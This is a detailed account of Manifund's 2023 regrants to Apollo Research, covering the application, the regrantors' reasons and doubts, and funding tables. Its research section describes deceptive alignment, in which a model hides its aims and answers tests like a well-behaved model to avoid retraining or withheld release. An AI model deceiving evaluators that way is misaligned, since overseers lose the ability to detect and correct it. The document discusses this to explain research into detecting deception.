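# Manifund's 2023 regrants to Apollo Research for interpretability and model evaluations

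## What Apollo asked for and how a Manifund regrant works

Apollo Research is an AI safety organisation in London that designs tests for AI models, above all tests that might catch a model deceiving the people who oversee it. In July 2023, about two months after its launch, Apollo asked for roughly $600,000 to hire three more researchers or engineers. It made the request on Manifund, a website where charitable projects publicly seek funding. Three regrantors, Tristan Hume, Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, gave nearly all of the first $310,249. A regrantor holds a budget from a donor and decides alone which projects receive it, an arrangement called regranting. Later gifts brought the total to $339,409.

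Manifund publishes grant applications and the deliberations about them, which most grantmakers keep private. Most of the record of this grant is therefore on one page, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, with Apollo's request at the top and the regrantors' reasons, their doubts and Apollo's replies below it.

### Apollo at its launch

Apollo Research announced its launch on 29 May 2023, describing itself as an "evals" group, short for evaluations of AI models (Apollo Research, 2023). It hoped to become an outside auditor for the companies that build the most advanced models. A longer version of the announcement listed a starting team of eight. Co-founder Marius Hobbhahn, the director and chief executive, had done a PhD in machine learning and worked as a fellow at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. Lee Sharkey led research and strategy, Chris Akin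 ran operations and Dan Braun was lead engineer. Lucius Bushnaq, Mikita Balesni and Jérémy Scheurer were research scientists, though Scheurer would not join until a few months later. The eighth member, Beren Millidge, soon left on good terms for another opportunity. That left seven people, which fits the application's count of six technical staff plus the chief operating officer.

Apollo acknowledged that eight people is a lot for a new research group. It expected the size to work because many of them had collaborated before and all of them agreed on a fairly concrete agenda. It still thought it should consolidate for a few months before growing further. But in the same answer, it said it was heavily bottlenecked by funding and would start hiring soon if money arrived. The request for three more salaries followed within about two months.

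Apollo had no charitable status of its own. Its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, was a registered US charity that received and administered money on its behalf. This arrangement let Apollo take donations as a 501(c)(3) organisation, the main category of tax-exempt charity in US law. Apollo planned to leave the arrangement after six to twelve months and had not yet decided what legal form it would take afterwards.

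### Why Apollo wanted to look inside models as well as test them

Apollo worried most about deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. It considered this a crucial step in many scenarios where AI causes a catastrophe, and thought it had received too little experimental study.

The obvious way to look for such a model is behavioural evaluation, which means giving the model tasks and judging from its outputs what it does or can do. This works as long as the model cannot recognise a test, or cannot work out what follows from failing one. If a model with hidden aims can do both, it would do best by answering exactly as a well-behaved model would, since a bad answer might lead its developers to retrain it or withhold it from release. A test that relies on outputs alone cannot then tell the two models apart, and writing more tests of the same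 kind does not help much. Apollo concluded in its application that a sufficiently advanced deceptive AI "could fool all behavioral tests".

If the two models behave the same way, the difference between them must lie in how they produce that behaviour. This is the reason for the interest in interpretability, research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. It is also why Apollo expected auditors to need some "white box" access, meaning access to a model's internals as well as its answers.

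The argument shows that behavioural tests will stop being sufficient at some level of capability, but not that anyone can detect deception from a network's internals. Apollo wrote in its launch post that interpretability was not yet usable on state-of-the-art models, so it split its research into two arms, which it intended to join later. Behavioural tests could produce information straight away, on models that Apollo considered too weak to do serious damage, while Apollo worked on making interpretability usable. In a hiring notice, Apollo made a more modest claim, that internals and behaviour together give stronger assurance than behaviour alone. This claim is easier to defend, and the two-arm plan requires nothing stronger.

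Apollo had two lines of interpretability research. One was a new unsupervised method, which looks for structure in a network without labelled examples. The other continued existing work on superposition, the tendency of networks to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so that a single neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. Early experiments looked promising, but Apollo said it was too early to tell whether the techniques were robust or would scale. It planned to run larger experiments quickly so that it could decide whether to expand the work or stop. It also wanted benchmarks for interpretability tools. One possible test is whether a tool can find a known algorithm or a deliberately planted backdoor in a network.

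Apollo's behavioural work started by breaking deception into components. A model that deceives strategically needs goals, the ability to reason about how to achieve them, and situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in. Apollo proposed to test for such components separately, partly for safety, using prompts and fine-tuning (a short round of further training). It compared this to showing that someone has enough uranium for a bomb without being able to build one. Apollo also proposed to measure deception as a whole.

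This was narrower than the programme of ARC Evals, another evaluation group, which used mostly behavioural tools to study a wide range of capabilities, including self-replication and acquiring resources. Apollo called its approach "narrow and deep" and considered the two complementary. It also said that detection would not make a deceptive model safe, but hoped that good detection would give researchers more than one attempt at alignment, because they could find a failure before release and try again.

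### From donor to bank account

Austin Chen, one of the people behind Manifund, launched the regranting programme on 5 July 2023 with the post Chen (2023), in *Announcing Manifund Regrants*. The idea came from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which gave away about $100 million in six months before the exchange collapsed. Manifund had about $2 million for a period of the same length. A grant passed through these steps:

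1. A donor gives money to Manifold for Charity, the US-registered charity that runs Manifund.
2. The donor divides the money among regrantors.
3. A regrantor chooses a project and publishes an explanation. The regrantor may approach someone directly, or the applicant may post a proposal on the site, where regrantors and ordinary donors can both fund it. Apollo posted its own proposal.
4. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission. Manifund reserves the right to veto a grant for any reason but undertakes to defer strongly to the regrantor's judgement.
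5. The recipient signs a grant agreement. Rachel Weinberg, who built the site, had to remind Apollo of this in the comments, since the money would not reach its account before then.
6. The recipient withdraws the money. In Apollo's account, Manifund lists four early donations followed by a single withdrawal of $310,249.

Regrants are attractive because they are fast. One person is responsible for each budget, no committee has to agree, and Manifund expected most regrants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. But hardly anyone second-guesses the regrantor's choice, because Manifund's staff mainly check eligibility. Manifund relied instead on publishing the names of the regrantor and recipient, the project description, the amount and the write-up, so that outsiders could object and regrantors would build up a track record. It sent applicants with sensitive projects to other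 funders.

An anonymous donor supplied $1.5 million of the roughly $2 million. Manifund's review of the year calls this donor "D" and says they met in May 2023. The programme opened with 14 unpaid regrantors, each with a budget of between $50,000 and $400,000. According to the review, D picked the five with the largest budgets. Manifund chose those with about $50,000 and funded their budgets mostly from a general support grant by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is largely financed by the investor Jaan Tallinn. The five large budgets had a maximum of about $400,000 each, or $2 million in total, but they drew on a pool of $1.4 million, so a large regrantor was not guaranteed the full amount.

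Personal networks mattered a lot in this system. Weinberg regretted that the first group of regrantors leaned heavily towards the San Francisco Bay Area and included few people from the UK. This might have put a London applicant at a disadvantage, but it probably didn't hurt Apollo, because Hume and Hubinger had both already met Hobbhahn and Sharkey.

Manifund expected to be most useful to people and organisations looking for $1,000 to $200,000, but Apollo asked for three times the upper figure. The request came to about 30% of the programme's total funds. It was also more than any single regrantor could give, so regrantors could only have met it in full by combining money from two or more budgets.

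### The application

Manifund's project page shows only relative dates, such as "over 3 years ago", so the date of Apollo's application has to come from other records. Austin Chen's newsletter *what we're funding (week 1)* (Austin, 2023), dated 15 July 2023, counted about $70,000 in commitments and did not mention Apollo. The next issue, *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, looks back on an event of 30 July and lists Apollo's $310,000 as the largest grant to date. Apollo wrote of late July as still to come. It therefore almost certainly applied in July 2023, more likely in the second half of the month, although its omission from the first newsletter is weak evidence because that issue covered only a few favourite proposals. Manifund's public data feed includes a creation time for every project, which would give the exact day.

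Apollo asked for money to fill three posts for a year: one on the evaluations team, one on the interpretability team, and one that could go to either or span both. It requested $600,000 in total, the midpoint of the $450,000 to $750,000 range implied by its estimate of $150,000 to $250,000 per post. Each estimate covered a London salary, benefits, visa sponsorship, computing power and other overheads. In a later comment, Apollo added pensions, insurance, travel and office space, and said it budgeted $200,000 per person.

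Apollo said it would spend the money on new staff because it had more research ideas than people to run the experiments. It expected new colleagues to fit in easily because the work was empirical and conceptually straightforward. It already had some money for hiring, but too little to meet its targets.

Several projects were already under way. The most specific part of the list was a set of four conceptual texts:

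- a general framework for auditing AI systems
- a theory of change for auditing, meaning an account of how audits would lead to safer AI
- a detailed definition of deceptive alignment
- a post on why models would develop strategic deception at all

Apollo wanted to extend its new interpretability method from small models to more and larger ones, and to design ways of measuring how well interpretability techniques work. It was also designing experiments on deception and planned a large suite of behavioural tests that would also cover situational awareness, goal-directedness and long-term planning. It intended to run these tests on models at the major AI companies and to develop general methods for model evaluation, then a very young field.

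Apollo gave dates for some of these plans. It would publish the conceptual posts in late July or early August, have results from both technical arms by the end of September, and have the new staff start by the end of the third quarter or early in the fourth. Apollo said what each post would be about, so the posts are easy to check. It was much less specific about the results, and didn't name an experiment or a model or say how large the test suite would be.

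Both research deadlines fell before the new employees were likely to have done any work. Apollo told a commenter that most hiring rounds take three months from job advertisement to first day, so a round that opened in late July would have ended in late October. Apollo's existing team did whatever work it published by September. Anyone judging the grant could use those deadlines to check whether Apollo kept its word, but the effect of the extra money could only appear later, and the application contained no milestones for that period.

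Apollo admitted a "low but non-zero chance" that its findings would help someone build more capable AI. It also said its research might cause accidents, since it involved testing for dangerous capabilities. It planned to publish a security policy soon, under which it would withhold results with dangerous consequences. In its launch post, Apollo had also acknowledged that it might accidentally create a dangerous deceptive model or publish what amounted to a blueprint for one. It argued that the information was worth the risk because the models of 2023 were too weak to cause the harms it feared. That reasoning weakens as models improve, and Apollo promised to revisit it regularly. These are all risks to the outside world. Hubinger's comments covered the risk that the project itself might disappoint, because Apollo grew too fast or never gained access to a leading company's models.

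Apollo also declined to publish a detailed list of its funders and offered to say more in private, which fit poorly with Manifund's emphasis on open records. It disclosed the main amounts after Chen asked.

In its May launch post, Apollo left open whether it would be a non-profit or a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. It wrote that it would ideally live on philanthropic or public money, and that selling audits might create bad incentives. In its Manifund application, Apollo said it planned to become a public benefit corporation within a year so that it could grow faster and draw on more kinds of funding. It would consider private investors who shared its aims if evaluations looked like a profitable business and donations fell short. A regrantor who supported Apollo in July 2023 was thus giving charitable money to a group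 that expected to be a company by the following summer. Manifund's rules allowed regrants even to existing for-profit companies, subject to due diligence.

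## Why the regrantors said yes, and what worried them

Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch each posted their reasons on Apollo's Manifund page. All three thought well of Hobbhahn and liked Apollo's choice of research. Only Hubinger and Abramovitch listed reservations.

### The three justifications

Tristan Hume worked on interpretability at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He started with the founders' record, writing that Hobbhahn and Sharkey had published work that contributed significantly to Anthropic's research on dictionary learning. Dictionary learning tries to undo superposition by describing a network's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns, chosen from a learned list with more entries than there are neurons. If it works, each pattern corresponds to one recognisable concept, and a researcher can see which concepts are active at any moment.

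Hume had also met both men and trusted them to do a good job. He wanted more people to work on evaluations of alignment and dangerous capabilities. He thought a group outside the major companies could make progress in Apollo's areas without much computing power, and that an employer in London could hire capable people who would have trouble getting a US visa.

Evan Hubinger was a safety researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older non-profit in the same field. He wrote that if he were designing the agenda of a new alignment organisation, it would be pretty close to Apollo's. He most liked the combination of deception tests with interpretability. He had mentored Hobbhahn in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with established researchers. He was confident Hobbhahn understood what the agenda required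 and could make a real attempt at it. He had also met Sharkey and felt much the same about him.

Marcus Abramovitch describes himself on his profile as a managing partner at AltX, a cryptocurrency hedge fund, and a former professional poker player and chemistry PhD student. He said he would have written up the grant himself if Hobbhahn had not. He considered the team very talented and committed to alignment, and he thought deception was tractable and possibly the most important problem. He thought Apollo might become a European centre for AI safety and might be able to spend more than $20 million a year within four years. He saw that capacity as an advantage because he believed that funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, had trouble spending large sums productively. He offered to bet that a review after 18 to 24 months would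 rank Apollo above most grants per dollar, though he admitted that the bet would be very hard to define.

Abramovitch also wanted Apollo to become a non-profit rather than a company that sells audits, and he thought funding in the first few years would be pivotal for this. Apollo had given some basis for that view at its launch, when it said the choice depended partly on how much philanthropic money it could raise. But by July it was already planning to become a public benefit corporation, and it did not address the question in its reply to Abramovitch. Apollo Research (2026) announced the conversion in January 2026.

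### What a reader can check

The regrantors based their decisions to fund Apollo on evidence about its people, its agenda and cost. The evidence about people mattered most, and part of it is easy to check because Hume linked to the work he had in mind.

Sharkey's contribution was Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. He wrote it at Conjecture, another AI safety company, with Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who were both on Apollo's list of starting members. They generated artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew the right answer. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the data. This is a small network trained to reproduce its input while a penalty keeps most of its internal units switched off. Somewhat to their surprise, it recovered the original features. It still recovered almost all of them when its dictionary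 of learned features was up to eight times larger than necessary, which matters because nobody knows how many features a real network has. Their results on a small language model looked different enough from those on artificial data that they called for further experiments.

In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Hume and his co-authors wrote that Sharkey's team had investigated the same approach and given helpful comments. Elsewhere in the update, Anthropic's researchers used a measure of success that Sharkey's team had introduced. They saw advantages in the team's autoencoder design, although they had found such autoencoders fragile to train. In October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) and called their approach similar to Sharkey's.

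It is harder to establish how much Sharkey's work influenced Anthropic's. Bricken and colleagues described the earlier interim reports as independent investigations prompted by one of Anthropic's own papers. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a researcher from another team wrote that both that team and Anthropic had followed the lead of Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, but did not know how directly the trio's post had inspired Anthropic. Hume, who worked on the project, was in a much better position to know.

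The evidence for Hobbhahn is weaker on this point. Anthropic's May update credits him with two posts on superposition and memorisation but does not mention him in connection with dictionary learning. Hume had linked to one of them, *More findings on memorization and double descent*, which Hobbhahn wrote during SERI MATS. In it, Hobbhahn reproduced part of the results of two Anthropic papers in very small networks. He also found, in three settings, a jump in error at the point where a network stops memorising individual examples and starts learning general features. Hume was a core contributor to one of the two papers, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), so he knew Hobbhahn as someone who had replicated and extended his own research. In a later comment on Manifund, Hume made the broader claim that Hobbhahn's research had helped inform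 the strategy of Anthropic's interpretability team. That seems a fairer description than the one in the grant write-up, but only someone inside the team could confirm it.

The remaining evidence about people comes from personal acquaintance. Hobbhahn's post thanks Hubinger for mentoring him, which confirms the relationship, but readers cannot check the impressions Hubinger formed. Abramovitch relied even more on personal judgement. He calls himself a very good judge of people and says he will fund a capable person he knows even when he cannot properly assess the research. When he funded another interpretability project at about the same time, he wrote that he was not equipped to judge the theory behind it. His support for Apollo is best read as a bet on Hobbhahn and the team.

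Apollo had published its agenda, so anyone could compare it with the posts that Hubinger linked to. But Hubinger's approval of the agenda is not independent of his tie to Hobbhahn. People who train under a researcher often come to share that researcher's view of what matters, so the resemblance would be stronger evidence if a stranger had written the agenda. An important part of the agenda, a new interpretability method, was also not public. Apollo said in its hiring notice that it was not yet discussing the method publicly because the information might be dangerous. Neither Hume nor Hubinger said whether he had seen the method.

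Hume's point about computing power holds for the early interpretability work. Sharkey's team used artificial data and a small language model, and Hobbhahn's code fitted into three notebooks. Even the network that Bricken and colleagues studied had only one layer of 512 neurons, although they trained their autoencoder on eight billion data points. Hume's point applies less well to Apollo's wider plans, because Apollo intended to move to larger models and told Chen that salaries and compute were its biggest costs.

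The visa argument is plausible but modest. Apollo's salary comparison in the same reply to Chen included a job at Anthropic's London office, so Apollo was not the only possible employer for such people. Apollo did say, however, that many talented people in the field could not find work. None of the three regrantors published an estimate of what Apollo would achieve per dollar.

### Growing too fast

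The most common worry was that the money would make Apollo expand its headcount too quickly. Hubinger feared this, though he wanted Apollo to be well funded. Anton Makiievskyi, a former poker player who volunteered for Manifund and donated his own money to projects there, called it his biggest concern and said he could only defer to people with relevant experience. He added that the grant looked amazing if cash really was the only limit on Apollo's output. Chen said that good people are hard to find and harder to manage, but he took this rule from technology start-ups and was less sure that it applied to research labs.

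Apollo replied with six reasons why it thought slow growth was the bigger risk in its case. Three of them explain why more staff would be useful: Apollo had more experiments to run than people to run them, good candidates were available and easy to integrate, and time was short. Time was short because Apollo expected many new evaluation groups that did not care about catastrophic risk, and it wanted there to be several leading groups that did. These three reasons do not rule out that growing too fast would make Apollo's work worse.

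Apollo addressed the worry directly with two other reasons, saying that its team already worked well together and that several members had experience supervising others. Both are relevant, but they are Apollo's assessments of itself. The team was also a group of about seven, most of whom had chosen each other, and new staff might change how well it worked together. In May, Apollo had also mentioned its members' earlier collaboration and its management capacity, but had still wanted a few months to consolidate.

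Apollo's remaining reason was that it could always stop hiring. If the first round was too much, it could postpone the next, whereas a group that is short of people cannot recruit them quickly. This is a good argument for hiring in rounds, but it is less reassuring about the first round, because an organisation usually learns that it has hired too many people after they have started, and letting them go is much harder than postponing hiring.

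Hubinger's concern applies much more to Apollo's larger hiring plans than to the three posts in its application. Three more employees would have taken Apollo from seven people to ten, which seems manageable. In its hiring notice, Apollo planned to make three to seven offers, and seven hires would have doubled its size. It told Chen that it would probably have 15 to 30 people by the following June if it could raise the money. On 4 June 2023, six days after its launch, Apollo raised its estimate of the additional funding it could use from $4–6 million to $7–10 million because it had revised its hiring plans. Hubinger wrote that he did not know exactly how many people Apollo planned to hire.

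### Access to the most advanced models

Hubinger's other reservation was that a small lab might struggle to access state-of-the-art models, which would slow its work substantially. He was especially worried that Apollo might attract people who would otherwise do safety research at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, where they could use such models every day. An arrangement with the labs to allow outside research would ease the problem, but he did not know whether Apollo could get one.

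Apollo did not reply to this on the Manifund page. The closest thing to an answer is in its launch post, which says that its research could advance interpretability and evaluations even if it never got access to audit a leading model, because academics and the labs could use the results. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it does little to justify funding the auditing, which Apollo could not do without the labs' cooperation.

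Apollo had thought about how to persuade labs to agree to audits. In its security policy of 26 July, Apollo Research (2023) offered to run evaluations in guarded rooms on a lab's premises, on computers with no network connection. It would also consider technical arrangements that hide the model's weights from the auditor, or letting the lab run some of Apollo's tests itself under oversight. Staff running an evaluation might see only the name "model 1" and not learn which company had built it. These proposals address the fear of losing valuable secrets, but a lab might also refuse because an audit takes up staff time or could produce an embarrassing result. Apollo had no means of compelling labs to take part in 2023, so their willingness was the doubt it had the least power to resolve by itself.

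Hubinger and Hume disagreed, at least in emphasis, about Apollo's position as an outsider. Hume supported Apollo partly because outsiders could make progress in its research areas, while Hubinger thought that being an outsider might hold it back. They may have had different parts of the work in mind, since small models are enough for much interpretability research but not for testing whether a frontier model deceives people. Abramovitch counted it as a strength that several of Apollo's staff could have worked at a top lab, but Hubinger saw this as a possible drawback, because the value of their work at Apollo depends on what they would have done elsewhere.

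### Cost per person

Abramovitch found Apollo quite expensive per person compared with other projects on Manifund. He still preferred it to independent researchers, and thought donors should, with rare exceptions, be wary of funding them until organisations like Apollo had all the money they needed.

Apollo answered that its $200,000 per person covered compute and overheads, which independent researchers usually leave out of their applications. It said many technical jobs at AI safety organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area paid starting salaries above $200,000 before these costs. A software engineer at Anthropic in London earned £250,000 to £420,000 before equity. Apollo put its own salaries at between a half and a tenth of those at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

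If the figures are right, Apollo was cheap for an employer competing with AI companies. But Abramovitch had compared it with the other projects on Manifund, and it does cost more than those. When he funded Joseph Bloom, an independent interpretability researcher, he thought $50,000 would keep Bloom comfortable for six months. That is $100,000 a year, half of Apollo's figure, though the gap would be smaller if Bloom's costs included an office and the other overheads. Whether the remaining difference is worth paying depends on how much more a researcher achieves with colleagues and supervision, and neither side had data on that. Apollo did argue to Chen that living from one short grant to the next drives away people with families, who are often the more experienced researchers.

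A donor who planned to support Apollo for several years should also have expected the $200,000 cost per person to rise, because Apollo wanted to increase salaries, perhaps until the large labs paid only 1.5 to 5 times as much.

### Speeding up AI

Abramovitch wondered why larger funders had not covered Apollo's whole budget. His best guess was that they feared seeding another "AI accelerator", a group that sets out to make AI safer and ends up advancing it, or that they wanted to save their money for other things.

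Apollo replied that it did not train models and that becoming a company that did would take a lot of effort. It also pointed to its new security policy. The first point is a convincing reason to doubt that Apollo would become a competitor to the big labs, but knowledge can spread even if it doesn't. In the policy, Apollo acknowledges that fundamental insights into how AI works could speed up progress without a matching gain in safety. Hobbhahn had met the same problem in his research on memorisation. He wrote that studying one question, how many concepts a network can store, might advance capabilities faster than alignment, and he was not sure it was worth pursuing.

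Apollo's main safeguard was "differential publishing", which means deciding project by project who may see the results. Every new project began as secret, open only to selected people, and anyone who wanted to share it more widely had to justify doing so. For experiments on dangerous capabilities, Apollo promised to consult outside experts when the stakes were high and never to train a model for catastrophically dangerous behaviour.

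This policy is more developed than one might expect from a two-month-old organisation. Its weakness is that, by default, the director decided how secret each project should be, in consultation with whoever had proposed it. Apollo had said only that it might give trusted outsiders a say later. Secrecy also prevents donors from judging results that they are not allowed to see.

### Two regrantors from Anthropic

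In the conflicts-of-interest entry of his write-up, Hubinger disclosed that Hobbhahn was his mentee in SERI MATS but did not list his own employer. Hume's write-up has no such entry, although he said that he had met the founders and that their work had contributed to Anthropic's. Manifund showed both men's jobs on its list of regrantors, so neither affiliation was hidden. Still, Anthropic was the kind of developer Apollo hoped to audit, and readers of the grant page had to make that connection themselves.

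Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* makes a good case for letting lab employees give money away. It argues that they have context and expertise that outsiders generally lack, and names Hubinger as an example. The Apollo grant supports this argument. An outsider could have read Sharkey's report but could hardly have known how Anthropic's team regarded it. Hubinger's warning about model access was also more specific than anything the other commenters wrote about Apollo's research.

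The first objection concerns the auditor's independence. An organisation that owes part of its early funding to two Anthropic employees might find it harder to publish a damaging report on Anthropic, and employees of a lab might prefer an auditor whose founders they know and like. The risk was limited, because the money belonged to Manifund's donors rather than Anthropic, and neither man attached any condition in the company's favour in his write-up. Hubinger was also supporting an organisation that competed with Anthropic for staff.

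Apollo later adopted rules on part of this problem. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out miscellaneous grants from organisations that Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate, and bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. The 2023 regrants would not have broken these rules, because they do not cover a lab's employees directing a third party's money.

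Insiders also tend to fund what they already believe in. Hume's team was working on superposition, and he supported people who had worked on it too. Hubinger supported a plan that resembled his own. Both may well have been right, but a good proposal built on different assumptions would have found it harder to win their support. The circle is also small, and Hobbhahn himself was later one of Manifund's 2025 regrantors.

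The support of three regrantors is weaker evidence than it sounds. Hume and Hubinger worked for the same company, knew the same two founders and decided their contributions together. Abramovitch brought an outside view, but mainly of the people. None of the three was a technical expert who didn't already know the founders.

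## How much was given, and how it fitted with Apollo's other money

Apollo's account page on Manifund lists every gift and withdrawal, but it gives only rough dates, such as "almost 2 years ago", and omits donors' names, so the names here come from other sources. Hubinger wrote that he was giving $100,000 as part of a joint $300,000 with Hume, which makes Hume's share $200,000. Marcus Abramovitch's profile on the site lists one gift to Apollo, of $9,999.

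| Approximate date | Gift | Donor | Apollo's withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | $200,000 | Tristan Hume | $310,249 (first four gifts) |
| Summer 2023 | $100,000 | Evan Hubinger | |
| Summer 2023 | $9,999 | Marcus Abramovitch | |
| Summer 2023 | $250 | Unknown | |
| Late 2023 | $160 | Unknown | $15,160 (with the next gift) |
| Around December 2023 | $15,000 | Unknown | |
| Mid-2024 | $4,000 | Unknown | $4,000 |
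| Around the start of 2025 | $10,000 | Unknown | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **$339,409** | | **$339,409** |

The later dates are estimates. An older copy of Manifund's account page, *Apollo Research*, lists the $15,000 as eleven months old, and both the $4,000 and Apollo's message linking to its one-year update as six months old. Apollo can hardly have written that update before its first anniversary in late May 2024, so the copy must date from late 2024 or after. That puts the $15,000 around December 2023 and the $4,000 around the middle of 2024. The $10,000 is missing from the older copy, so it came later.

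Five of the eight gifts have no known donor. One commenter on the project page calls their own donation small but doesn't give an amount. The two larger unexplained gifts, of $15,000 and $10,000, may have been regrants. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) credits Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch with $335,000 between August and December 2023, but all the gifts up to the end of that year, from anyone, total at most $325,409. Adding the $15,000 and $10,000 to the three original regrants gives $334,999, so Manifund may have counted both as regrants and misdated the $10,000 gift by about a year. In that case Hume or Hubinger gave them, since Abramovitch's profile shows only his $9,999. This is a guess from arithmetic, and Manifund could instead have made an error in the total.

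### How Hume and Hubinger settled on $300,000

Hubinger wrote on Manifund that he and Hume were both excited about Apollo, but Hume preferred it more strongly to the other grants he could make, so Hume gave the larger share of their joint grant. Hume's $200,000 was half of the largest budget any regrantor could have.

Hubinger thought $300,000 was a reasonable sum to get Apollo's initial operations going, ideally alongside other funders. That reason fits a group with no money better than it fits Apollo, which had already raised about $2 million and was asking for three additional salaries. Neither man explained why about half of the request was the right amount.

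Abramovitch didn't explain why he chose $9,999 either. His profile lists about $69,000 in gifts to five projects from roughly the same period, including $25,000 for the independent researcher Joseph Bloom. He gave Bloom two and a half times as much as Apollo, despite his stated preference for Apollo over independent researchers. The sizes of the gifts are consistent with that preference if he thought Apollo's larger funders should pay most of its costs.

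At Apollo's own figure of $200,000 per person per year, the total from Manifund comes to:

- $339,409 ÷ $200,000 ≈ 1.7 person-years
- $339,409 ÷ $600,000 ≈ 57% of the request

Given the application's range of costs, the first figure could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.3 person-years. Three new employees would have used up the whole sum in just under seven months. Only the first $310,249 was available when Apollo was planning its autumn hiring, and that would have covered the three for about six months. Apollo had to find the rest of their first year's costs elsewhere.

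### Apollo's other early money

When Apollo Research announced its launch in May 2023, it had starter funding but estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year. The largest grant, dated the following month, came from Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records $1,535,480 for start-up costs, with a focus on interpretability and detecting deception.

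It is unclear whether Apollo had already counted this grant as starter funding. If it had not, Open Philanthropy closed the entire funding gap within weeks of the launch. That would fit better with Apollo's statement on Manifund that it had enough money to run for about a year with its team at the time.

The next largest source was Jaan Tallinn, whose money reached Apollo by three routes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), or SFF, shows them in one row of its results for the second half of 2023:

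- $490,000 came through SFF itself. Apollo received all of this as a speculation grant, an advance that SFF pays before a round closes and sets against the final award.
- $277,169 came through Lightspeed Grants, a programme with its own panel of recommenders and Tallinn as its largest funder. The first instalment was $239,500.
- $115,331 came through Survival and Flourishing .Com (SFC), a related body.

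Together these total $882,500. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund's summary of all its rounds lists $643,000 for Apollo in the same round. The $239,500 difference is exactly the first Lightspeed instalment. Subtracting the first instalment also gives the summary's figures for other recipients, such as Epistea and Amodo Design, so the summary evidently omits first instalments.

Apollo also mentioned a small number of other funders who had given less than $200,000 between them. Its known funding for 2023 was therefore roughly as follows:

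| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $1,535,480 |
| Jaan Tallinn, through SFF, Lightspeed and SFC | $882,500 |
| Donors on Manifund, to the end of 2023 | $325,409 |
| Other funders | under $200,000 |
| **Total** | **$2.74–2.94 million** |

Manifund's share was 11 or 12%. It is easy to count Tallinn's money twice and get this share wrong. The "~$500k" that Apollo reported from SFF in the summer is the same money as the $490,000 in SFF's results, and adding it to the full row's $882,500 would give nearly $1.4 million. Adding the Lightspeed grant to the summary's $643,000 is also wrong, because that figure already includes the second instalment of $37,669.

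In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave Apollo another $2,178,700 for general support, and SFF recommended a further $251,000. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026) dates the Open Philanthropy grant to May. Including these two grants lowers Manifund's share to between 6 and 7%.

Some of Apollo's founders had received grants before Apollo existed. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists $30,103 for Hobbhahn from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers, decided in February 2022. AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* describes this as a nine-month stipend for independent research alongside his PhD, but dates the award to July. In May 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund also gave Hobbhahn $50,000 to pilot a programme for bringing promising people into AI safety, and gave Lucius Bushnaq and two colleagues $125,000 to study modularity in neural networks.

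### Whether Apollo needed Manifund's money

A grant's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If someone else would soon have paid for the same three positions, the regrants mostly changed who paid and when Apollo could hire.

Chen raised this problem on the project page before the regrantors had committed money. He had heard almost nothing but praise for Apollo and thought Manifund was bound to fund it, so the question was how much to give. Playing devil's advocate, he said he expected Apollo to have a lot of money already and to receive more soon, probably from Lightspeed and SFF. He also suggested that regrantors might be most useful as the first funders of individuals and new organisations and could leave larger grants to others.

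Chen asked Apollo to publish at least the total it had raised. Apollo had withheld its funders' names until then, but it asked the biggest ones for permission and reported about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and about $500,000 from SFF. Both amounts match what the funders later published. The smaller funders stayed anonymous, but the disclosure gave the regrantors most of what they needed to judge whether Apollo was short of money. Chen's guess about Lightspeed was also right.

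Apollo answered that whether this was "a lot" depended on the comparison. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had started with $10 million and received another $10 million after a year. A second non-profit had started with $14.5 million. Apollo thought it could productively spend $5–7 million in its first year and $10–20 million in its second. Its known funding for 2023 was 39–59% of that first-year estimate. But the other two organisations aimed to pay salaries competitive with those at big technology companies, and Apollo did not. An applicant's own estimate of how much it could use is also weak evidence of how much it should get.

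Apollo's more specific reply was that it had asked for these three posts because no other funder had covered them. Other grants may not have been meant for these posts, but going by Apollo's own numbers, it could probably have started hiring anyway. Seven people at $200,000 each cost $1.4 million a year. Apollo had between $2.0 and $2.2 million, which leaves $0.6–0.8 million, or about enough to employ three more people for a year. This calculation is rough, because the $200,000 average may leave out some of the costs of setting up an organisation, and Apollo had already set some money aside for other hires.

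Apollo's case is stronger here, because hiring on that basis would have left it with little in reserve. It told Chen that planning becomes much easier with more than ten months of runway, the time an organisation can operate on its existing money. Experienced people are also less willing to join a group that might soon run out of money. The regrants helped only a little, since $310,249 would fund a team of ten for less than two months.

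The best argument that the regrants made a difference is probably their timing. Apollo wanted new staff to start in early autumn, and SFF's round was still open when Apollo replied to Chen. Apollo eventually received another $392,500 from Lightspeed and SFC, about two-thirds of what it had requested on Manifund. Without the regrants, Apollo would most likely have hired some of the same people later, or hired them on time with less money in reserve.

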